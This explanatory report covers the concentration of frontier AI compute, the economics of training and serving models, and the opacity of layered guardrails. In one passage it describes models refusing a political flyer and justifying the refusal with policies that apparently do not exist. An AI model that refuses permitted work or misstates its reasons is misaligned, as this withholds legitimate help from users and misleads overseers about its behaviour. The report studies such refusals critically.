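# Concentration of compute and the opacity of frontier AI guardrails

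## Compute, guardrails and the concern that links them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A guardrail is any measure a developer or operator uses to limit or steer what a model does, whether in its training or in a contract. The few companies with enough compute to build the most capable models also decide what those models refuse and whose instructions they follow, and they publish only part of what they decide.

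### What compute buys

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer they want, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the ones those people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, so its abilities seem to have come mostly from pre-training. Post-training improved its factual accuracy and its adherence to the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

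The return on compute is unusually predictable. OpenAI's engineers fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to a series of small models. C is the compute spent on training, L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text it has not seen), c is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Loss is not the same as usefulness, and OpenAI noted that some abilities remained hard to forecast. Still, a company with such a curve has a fairly safe reason to buy more chips.

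A developer still needs data centres full of chips after it has finished training a model. Running the model, called inference, uses compute for every request, and the popular products have hundreds of millions of users. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists other requirements for training and serving models at this scale, including skilled staff, electricity, water and a way to reach customers.

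A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and in October 2026 the company removed it from its API, the interface through which other businesses pay to use its models. Many people use frontier models without knowing it, because the same model can run both the developer's own chatbot and a bank's customer-service tool. A limit inside the model can therefore affect every product built on it.

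### One request, six layers

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on content decisions at Meta, tested ten commercial models in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Its researchers told each model that there was a protest in a certain country and asked for a flyer criticising one of that country's leaders or institutions. When the target was the King of Thailand, Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined, citing lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult royalty. The researchers had sent the request from Australia to servers mainly in the United States.

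A guardrail can act on a request like this in six places. In the table, an operator is a business that builds its own product on somebody else's model.

| Layer | Who sets it | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Very little |
| Post-training | Developer | The written rules, if the developer publishes them |
| System prompt | Developer and operator | Usually nothing |
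| Safety filter | Developer, operator or cloud host | At most, that something blocked the answer |
| Usage policy | Developer | The text, but little of its enforcement |
| Restricted access | Developer | Which models an account can reach |

Developers choose and filter a model's training data, and they may remove material on purpose. A model may also pick up habits that nobody chose. If most of the text about the Thai king is deferential, or treats criticism of him as dangerous, the model may do the same. Users have almost no way to check for either. OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-4 on publicly available data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other providers, but gave no further details about how it built the dataset.

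In post-training, the developer trains the model towards a set of rules, which some developers publish as a model specification. One example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), cited here in its October 2025 version; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. If the flyer request had gone to an OpenAI model, the specification would seem to favour writing the flyer. OpenAI instructs its models not to avoid a subject merely because it is controversial, and generally to argue any side when a user asks. But the specification also requires models to avoid behaviour that could violate laws, and users cannot override that requirement. Careful readers could disagree about whether the relevant law is Thai law, which punishes criticism of the king, or Australian law, which does not.

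A model may not follow its developer's rules, even when they are clear. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on rules such as the one about political manipulation. Those models are now old, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the specification, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended.

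A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Both OpenAI and the operator can insert one. If an operator such as a travel company tells its assistant to stay out of politics, the assistant will refuse to write a political flyer, and the user won't see who asked for the refusal. OpenAI instructs its models to keep the wording of system prompts private by default, and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. Operators may not know that OpenAI has added a prompt above theirs. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts in its own products to compromise objectivity on purpose, but that promise does not cover what operators write.

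A safety filter is a separate program that checks the request or the answer and can block either. Both the company that trained the model and the company that hosts it may supply one. The Oversight Board accessed its ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off those services' own filters. Ordinary users of a finished product cannot turn them off. The Board's results therefore concern the models without those filters, and someone using a chatbot app might get more refusals than the Board did.

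The *usage policy* is a contract that binds the user, whereas the other layers mostly act on the text. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws. A protester in Bangkok could therefore get the flyer from the model and still breach the terms by handing it out. Anyone can read the policy, but how a company monitors accounts and decides which ones to act against is less visible. OpenAI treats that work as separate from its model specification.

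*Restricted access.* Some models are not open to everyone. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it excluded free accounts. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes a stricter case, a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak, whose two access tiers are both limited to approved defenders. A request for a flyer needs no such approval, but the user's account still determines which model receives it, and two models from the same company may answer differently.

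Outsiders cannot tell which layer stopped the flyer. The Oversight Board warns against relying on a model's explanation of its own refusal, because that explanation is only more generated text. Some models' responses to the researchers cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders, such as Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but the same models then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, the policy did not exist. Refusals were more than twice as common for countries that punish political criticism, but the Board does not claim to know whether training data, post-training, a deliberate restriction or some mixture caused this.

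### Bias policy and alignment policy

These layers contain two kinds of rule. One kind, bias policy, covers how a model treats groups of people and contested subjects. Examples include OpenAI's instruction that no topic is off limits and any rule on whether a model should treat the Thai king the same way as the British one.

An alignment policy covers which goals, values and instructions a model follows. OpenAI's main example is its "chain of command", which ranks instructions by source. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next are OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of the operator (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), then those of the user. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even a hint from context can override.

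A model's default stance on a subject can conflict with the ranking of whose instructions it follows, and then the ranking matters more. OpenAI's default is a balanced answer on political questions. But in one of its examples, an operator instructs the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply. OpenAI notes that the end user may not know the operator has changed the default. Someone who checked only the bias policy would wrongly conclude that the model in that product is even-handed.

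### Where the worry began

Well before chatbots became popular, researchers were uneasy about who could afford compute. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see who was publishing. They took 2012 as the turning point because a model trained on graphics chips won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, that year, and the field adopted its method, deep learning, unexpectedly fast. This shift had little effect on conferences outside AI, so they used those conferences to estimate what AI conferences would have looked like without it. Compared with that estimate, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

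They named the cause the "compute divide", but the evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. It comes from an analysis of the papers' wording, and they attribute the gap only partly to compute. They also argued that a narrower and less diverse set of researchers would be worse at catching bias in AI systems. This is plausible, but the study counted papers and did not measure bias.

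OpenAI became more secretive with its GPT-4 report, which described the model's capabilities at length but withheld its size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. The company cited competition and safety, and said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those concerns against transparency. Three years earlier, it had published a long research paper on GPT-3. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), readers have to piece together the record of the models after GPT-4 from system cards (a developer's reports on a model's risks and safeguards), launch posts and product pages.

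Over time, OpenAI disclosed less about how it makes its models but rather more about how it wants them to behave. It released a long system card with the GPT-4 report and published the first version of its model specification in 2024.

### The chain of claims

The concern is an argument in five steps. Few organisations can build frontier models. They set the rules that the models follow. The rules are partly hidden. The people subject to the rules cannot easily leave or help decide them. Therefore, power over what people can find out, and what they can do with these systems, goes unchecked. Each step depends on different evidence and may be wrong, so each needs its own test.

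The claim that few organisations can build frontier models can be tested by measurement. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that a small number of corporations and countries hold most of the necessary compute, talent and data. This concentration could matter less than it appears to if models somewhat behind the frontier are good enough for most purposes and many organisations can build them.

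The claim that the builders set the rules can also be wrong in other ways. Operators write system prompts and can sometimes turn filters off, although the Oversight Board expects restrictions inside the model to be harder to undo. A government may set a rule that a company only applies. If a refusal comes from an accident of the training data, there may be no rule behind it, and then publishing every rule would not explain it.

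Secrecy varies by layer, as the flyer showed. AI companies publish their usage policies but not most of their training data, so a general complaint that they are opaque does not help an official decide what to ask for.

The companies' best reply is that people can leave. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. Marciniak doubts that the market is so open. A customer that has fitted its data, security and staff training to one supplier pays a good deal to switch, and several competing models may run on the same company's cloud. OpenAI also collects public comments on its specification and has changed the text in response, but its own people approve the changes.

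The conclusion depends on there being no other check. Marciniak considers the danger greatest when the service matters to people's economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. Marciniak does not treat concentration in itself as a violation of anybody's rights. In the opinion piece *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that executives and officials are settling high-stakes questions in private, and points to a voluntary accord on safety standards that the heads of the leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Austin also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had already opened an investigation into several of the signatories, and that President Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory power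 if they tried to slow AI development. Companies in that position do face a check, but the officials who control it may have different aims from the person asking for a flyer.

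## How to measure the concentration of compute

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute. The five frontier developers with the most compute, a different list, probably used less than half of it. No firm released a dominant share of that year's models, but organisations in two countries released almost nine in ten. These figures are compatible because each measures something different. The choice of measure can therefore easily exaggerate or understate how few organisations can build frontier models.

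### Shares and squared shares

The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest few firms, but it ignores how those firms divide their part. Five firms with 14% each hold 70% of a market, and so do one firm with 58% and four with 3%. Competition authorities usually prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares every participant's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

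Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The five equal firms score 980 and the lopsided group scores 3,400, before counting the other 30% of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies currently treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on the AI supply chain, used this scale for everything from mineral refining to finished models. In 2025, for example, Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in the paper's sample and American organisations released 41%. Those two shares alone give 48² + 41² = 2,304 + 1,681 = 3,985. The remaining 11% would add 121 points if a single third country had released it, and almost nothing if many countries had. Because small participants hardly affect the index, Akimitsu leaves out the squares of any that a source reports only as a combined total, which makes the published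 values slight underestimates. Rounding matters about as much, since the raw counts, 79 and 68 models out of 164, give 4,040.

Dividing 10,000 by the index turns it into a number of equal-sized participants. For 3,985 the answer is 2.5 countries.

### Chips owned

The 71% figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who holds the world's AI chips. It is the combined share of the five largest hyperscalers, which are owners of large data centres. The same firms held 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

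Chips vary widely in speed, so the group converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. It takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion works best for training, because running a model depends more on how quickly a chip moves data in and out of memory, which peak speed doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by peak speed had grown only 2.6-fold.

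No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI has to infer who owns them. Its *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements to investors, which attribute about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI then uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half between companies, and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but that would have meant Nvidia chips took a falling share of Meta's spending in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for Meta to about 13%.

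Estimates built this way change when someone finds a mistake. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI had earlier put the five firms' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The correction alone is enough to raise that share from two-thirds to 70%. A month earlier, new information from Amazon had led Epoch AI to cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. The rise of seven or eight points since early 2024 appears in both the older and the newer figures, so it is more reliable than the exact level.

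Five firms hold 71% of world compute, but their HHI score depends on how that share is divided among them. Google holds about 25% and Meta roughly 11%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves about 35% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three held equal shares, the five firms would score about 1,150. If the split were as uneven as possible with Google still the largest, they would score just under 1,500. Smaller owners add little. The same holdings can therefore support both an alarming headline about five firms and a finding that the market falls short of "highly concentrated".

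### Chips used

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use because they rent from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its ownership data count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so anyone who uses these data to compare AI developers will miss two of the most important ones.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) made a first attempt in May to measure compute by user instead. It estimated that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate for each developer in September. The table compares these estimates with a world total of 16 million operating H100-equivalents.

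| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta |
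| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | SpaceX |

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. Chinese developers are missing from the data so far.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were operating. A maker books the sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a firm that assembles servers, and the final buyer still has to install it. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months. The figure of 16 million operating at the end of 2025 assumes a typical delay of one quarter. With a delay of two quarters, it falls to 12 million.

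The assumed delay between a chip's sale and its operation matters a lot because sales are growing so fast. The five developers' 6.1 million comes to 31% of chips sold, 38% of chips operating after a one-quarter delay and 51% after a two-quarter delay. The last figure is probably a little high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for the Google and Meta labs, which start from chips sold. If all five developers were at the top of their ranges at once, which is very unlikely, they would have 55% of the 16 million chips operating after a one-quarter delay. Their share of operating chips is therefore probably, but not certainly, under half.

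Another common error is to credit all of Google's chips to Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) works through the steps from one to the other:

1. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.
2. About 69% were operating, which leaves 3.4 million.
3. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. DeepMind's models account for perhaps 35% of that half, because the cloud business also sells access to them.
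4. The other half serves Google's own products and research, and DeepMind's share of it is perhaps 57%.
5. Averaging 35% and 57% gives 46%, and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million.

Crediting everything to the lab would overstate its compute about threefold. The shares in steps 3 and 4 involve a good deal of guesswork, so DeepMind has the widest range in the table. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and the group converted this into chips using the power that each type draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors.

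Compute is also hard to attribute when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model for its own customers. OpenAI cannot move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its total for OpenAI. They may equal up to a quarter of the compute that OpenAI rents directly. Epoch AI does count the chips that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. For studying guardrails, both sets of chips count as the developer's compute, because the developer sets the limits inside the model.

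The gap between who owns compute and who uses it has widened in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceX, which has a competing AI lab. Google, which owns more AI compute than anyone else, signed a deal to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October.

Most of the remaining compute does something other than run frontier models. Meta uses about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, and other companies use theirs for image generation, biology or smaller language models. The HHI depends heavily on whether these chips are included. If the market is all 16 million operating H100-equivalents, the five developers contribute only about 325 points. If the market is the 6.1 million that they use themselves, the index is about 2,200, well above the official threshold. Akimitsu argues for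 drawing the boundary where substitution becomes hard, but that does not settle this case, because Meta could physically move many chips from Instagram to a language model but would lose advertising revenue.

### Whether the leaders' share will grow

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI used these rates for a simple projection, which it called naive. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and that theirs grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

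share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. The share doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. Their contribution to the HHI would quadruple over the same period, because the index sums the squares of the shares. For example, two firms with 10% each contribute 200 points, and two with 20% each contribute 800.

The formula puts the two firms' share above 100% in the sixth year, so before then their growth must slow or the industry's must speed up. The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates. According to Epoch AI, world compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, the two firms would double their share in 1.6 years if they still quadruple their compute each year, but would need almost five years if they only triple it.

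The latest evidence on the firms themselves is their spending on compute, which is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This is hard to convert into growth in computing power because prices change. A dollar has historically bought about 30% more computing power each year, which would put both firms at or above fourfold growth, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026 as supply tightened. The projection shows how a modest difference in growth can turn a minority share into a majority within a few years, but it is a poor guide to when that would happen.

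### Cloud revenue

Cloud revenue is easier to find than chip counts because companies report it to investors. For 2025, Akimitsu puts the three largest providers' combined market share at 63% and the market's HHI at 1,410. Three equal firms with a combined 63% share would contribute 1,323 to the index, so nearly all of it comes from the top three.

Cloud revenue has gaps as a measure of AI compute. It leaves out Meta, which has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute but no cloud business. It also leaves out the half of Google's AI compute that Google uses itself. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again, so it receives the revenue for hardware that another firm owns. Cloud revenue also includes services unrelated to AI, such as storing payroll records. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy for reasons like these.

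Cloud revenue describes the market facing universities and start-ups that have to rent compute. The chips that Google keeps for Gemini are irrelevant to these customers, who cannot rent them.

### Models used and models released

A concentration index based on usage better reflects whose guardrails people encounter. Akimitsu calculated one from OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of usage, no other reached 16%, and the index was 1,149, equivalent to about nine firms with equal shares.

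OpenRouter's customers, however, have chosen a service designed to make switching between models easy, so they probably spread their requests around more than most users do. Chinese developers' models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and the requests they type into ChatGPT do not pass through OpenRouter. An index that included those requests could be much higher, but OpenRouter's data is not enough to calculate it.

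Counting model releases gives the lowest concentration figure. Akimitsu reports an HHI of around 490 by developer for 2025, equivalent to about twenty firms of equal size. This count gives a model that hundreds of millions of people use the same weight as one that almost nobody uses, and a company that releases five sizes of one model may count for more than a company that puts all its compute into a single large one. The sample also includes 164 "frontier" models for one year, which is a loose definition of the term. The count is good evidence that many organisations can train a respectable model, but weak evidence of how many can train the best.

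### Countries

When Akimitsu groups the same releases by the developer's country, the HHI rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The model layer is therefore concentrated by country, even though it is fragmented by firm.

The 2026 figure is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because it covers only 23 models released through July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries gives exactly 5,539. If one of the leading country's 16 models had come from the runner-up instead, the index would have been about 5,200. The last full year, 2025, is a safer endpoint, and the shares in the worked example give it an index of roughly 4,000. That is still a clear rise from 2023, but less than half the rise to the 2026 figure.

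The index also does not show which country leads. By usage on OpenRouter, China's 66% and America's 33% give an index of about 5,450. By chip ownership, the five American hyperscalers' 71% gives the United States at least 5,041 on its own, while Chinese companies hold just over 5% of world compute, according to Epoch AI. The two indices are close, although China leads in usage and the United States leads in chip ownership. Anyone who says that AI is concentrated in one country should therefore specify which measure they mean.

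The 5% figure for China leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI now estimates separately, and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The ownership data also classify chips by the owner's nationality and do not track where they are. An American company's data centre in another country counts as American, though the host government may be able to regulate it or switch it off.

### Further up the supply chain

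Akimitsu's main finding is that the index rises steeply along the supply chain, from the models back to the machines and materials that chip makers need.

| Market | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases, by developer | Not given | about 490 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | 19% (one firm) | 1,149 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
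| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

The paper gives no index for AI chips, only the figure that a single firm supplies about 86% of them. That firm is evidently Nvidia, and an 86% share would imply an HHI of at least 7,400. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold just over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total, which would imply an HHI of about 4,200. The gap is most likely due to market-share figures leaving out chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Whether those chips compete with Nvidia's is another question about how to define the market.

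High scores at this end of the chain reflect a different kind of power. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the lithography machines in the last row, could stop new chips from being made, but it doesn't decide what a chatbot refuses. A high score also doesn't always mean high prices for AI developers. Akimitsu notes that an input's price affects a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by a tenth of a percent, so the danger is losing the supply.

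### Which measure for which question

A researcher can identify who could cut off a developer's access to compute by looking at chip ownership together with rental contracts. A list of developers doesn't show that Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google, or whether competing models share a cloud.

The number of chips used is the better measure of who could train the next frontier model, and it should include only operating chips. Stating the market boundary also helps, because the five leading developers have a modest share of all the world's AI chips but a dominant share of those already working on frontier models. A competition authority has to settle that boundary before it can meaningfully apply the 1,800 threshold. Cloud revenue suits the narrower question of what choices customers have if they must rent.

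A government worried about being denied access needs figures by country, preferably covering the ownership and location of compute as well as model releases. It also needs the figures for chip-making equipment and materials. Counts of model releases are most useful for judging whether a country or firm has the skill to train models at all.

For guardrails, the most relevant number would be the share of people's requests that go to models following each company's rules. It would have to cover the chatbot apps, the models inside other companies' products, and the copies that cloud companies run. None of the five measures does this. OpenRouter's figures leave out the apps, and compute used for inference is only a rough substitute because some answers take far more compute than others. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Officials would learn more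 about which companies' rules apply to people's requests from comparable figures for the other developers, and from the number of requests each one handles, than from a more precise version of the 71% figure.

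## Why few firms and states can train and run frontier models

Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and serving it to customers can cost just as much. A newcomer also needs scarce chips and memory, a site with a power connection and, if it is Chinese, a way to get computing power despite American export controls.

### What one training run costs

Suppose a developer wants to train a hypothetical model using 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. It rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

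10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 694 million chip-hours

694 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $1.4 billion

694 million chip-hours ÷ 100,000 chips ≈ 6,940 hours, or 289 days

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the assumed speed is only about 40% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Even 40% may be too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that two Chinese developers got 15% to 35% of peak speed in the first stages of training, using a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 15%, the run would need almost 1.9 billion chip-hours.

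The price of $2 an hour is out of date. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 in an index of actual deals and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. At those prices, the run would cost $1.9 billion or $2.5 billion. Newer chips would lower the cost, since computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

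Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of training costs up to July 2026. These put the most expensive run on public record at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The estimates spread the price of the hardware over its useful life, so they leave out the profit a cloud provider would make by renting it out. They may also miss the largest runs, because developers disclose little about them.

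A developer could in principle finish in 96 days by using 300,000 chips, but larger clusters break down more often. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that a run on 3,000 chips has a hardware failure about every ten hours. Failures, restarts and maintenance account for roughly 30% of the run's cost. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 100,000, there would be a failure every 18 minutes. Adding a 30% loss to the assumptions above would raise the requirement to 992 million chip-hours and the cost to $2.7 billion at October's transaction price.

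### From one run to a working company

Developers use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs that produce released models, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 10% of this went to final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, spent 23% and 12% on final runs. With similar proportions, a developer that spent $1.9 billion a year on final runs would need between $8 billion and $20 billion a year for all its research compute.

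Epoch AI has broken down the accounts of three developers. The Anthropic column relies on press reports of the company's projections, so it is less certain than the other two.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
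| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | Included above | 86 | 48 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

All three spent far more than they earned, so a newcomer needs investors who will cover large losses. Spending has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

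Most software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but when customers use an AI model ten times as much, the provider pays roughly ten times as much to run it, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains. A developer that raised only enough money to train a model could not afford to offer it to the public.

Data is a smaller obstacle, but it favours the same companies. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that good public text is running out, while large technology companies hold search records, emails and videos that nobody else can use. Websites have also begun to block the programs that collect training data. In one survey, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's program. Developers can partly replace missing text with artificial data, but generating it takes more compute.

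### Chips and memory

Nvidia, Google and a few other companies design AI chips, but nearly all rely on TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture the chips. TSMC prints the processors with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which moves data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package.

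A rival at any of these steps would face high fixed costs and years of development, and would have to learn much of the craft by doing it. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) adds that customers build their software around one maker's chips, which makes switching costly.

The scarcest component limits the supply of AI chips, because each chip needs all of its components. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. They could have obtained more wafers by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but there was little high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging left to buy.

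Shortages of this kind can ease. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. But expansion takes time, and even a buyer at the front of the queue waits more than half a year, because TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and installation takes roughly three more months.

Memory, unlike gallium, also affects the price of chips because it makes up so much of their cost. *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, so if memory prices doubled, component costs would rise by 63%.

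When chips are scarce, newcomers depend on how sellers ration them. Marciniak notes that established companies can reserve capacity years ahead. Korinek and Vipra mention reports that the US Justice Department was concerned about how Nvidia allocated its chips. Developers also have to keep buying new chips, because older ones stop being used to train frontier models. For leading designs since 2017, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

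### Electricity

According to *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that price, replacing the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion. Operating costs are small by comparison, so a developer can afford expensive electricity but may lack a connection to the grid.

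A new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, according to Akimitsu. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) gives European examples. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the country now requires new ones to supply matching generation or storage. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the grid's spare capacity, some housing developments faced a possible wait until 2037.

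These delays favour whoever already has a grid connection. They also limit which states can host frontier compute, since a government that can pay for chips may still have no site with the power to run them.

### Leases and guarantees

Few developers could pay to train and run frontier models from their own revenue. In November 2025 Anthropic, then earning less than $9 billion a year, announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan, almost all of it taken on by other companies.

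The largest deal pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips:

1. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose.
2. AI XPV Platform buys the chips in stages as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if it stops paying.
4. Broadcom, a supplier that profits when customers deploy more TPUs, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Its reported maximum loss is $29 billion.

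Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of guaranteed debt but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. The guarantee is worth at most that much, because the guaranteed lenders also have first claim on the money, which accounts for part of the difference.

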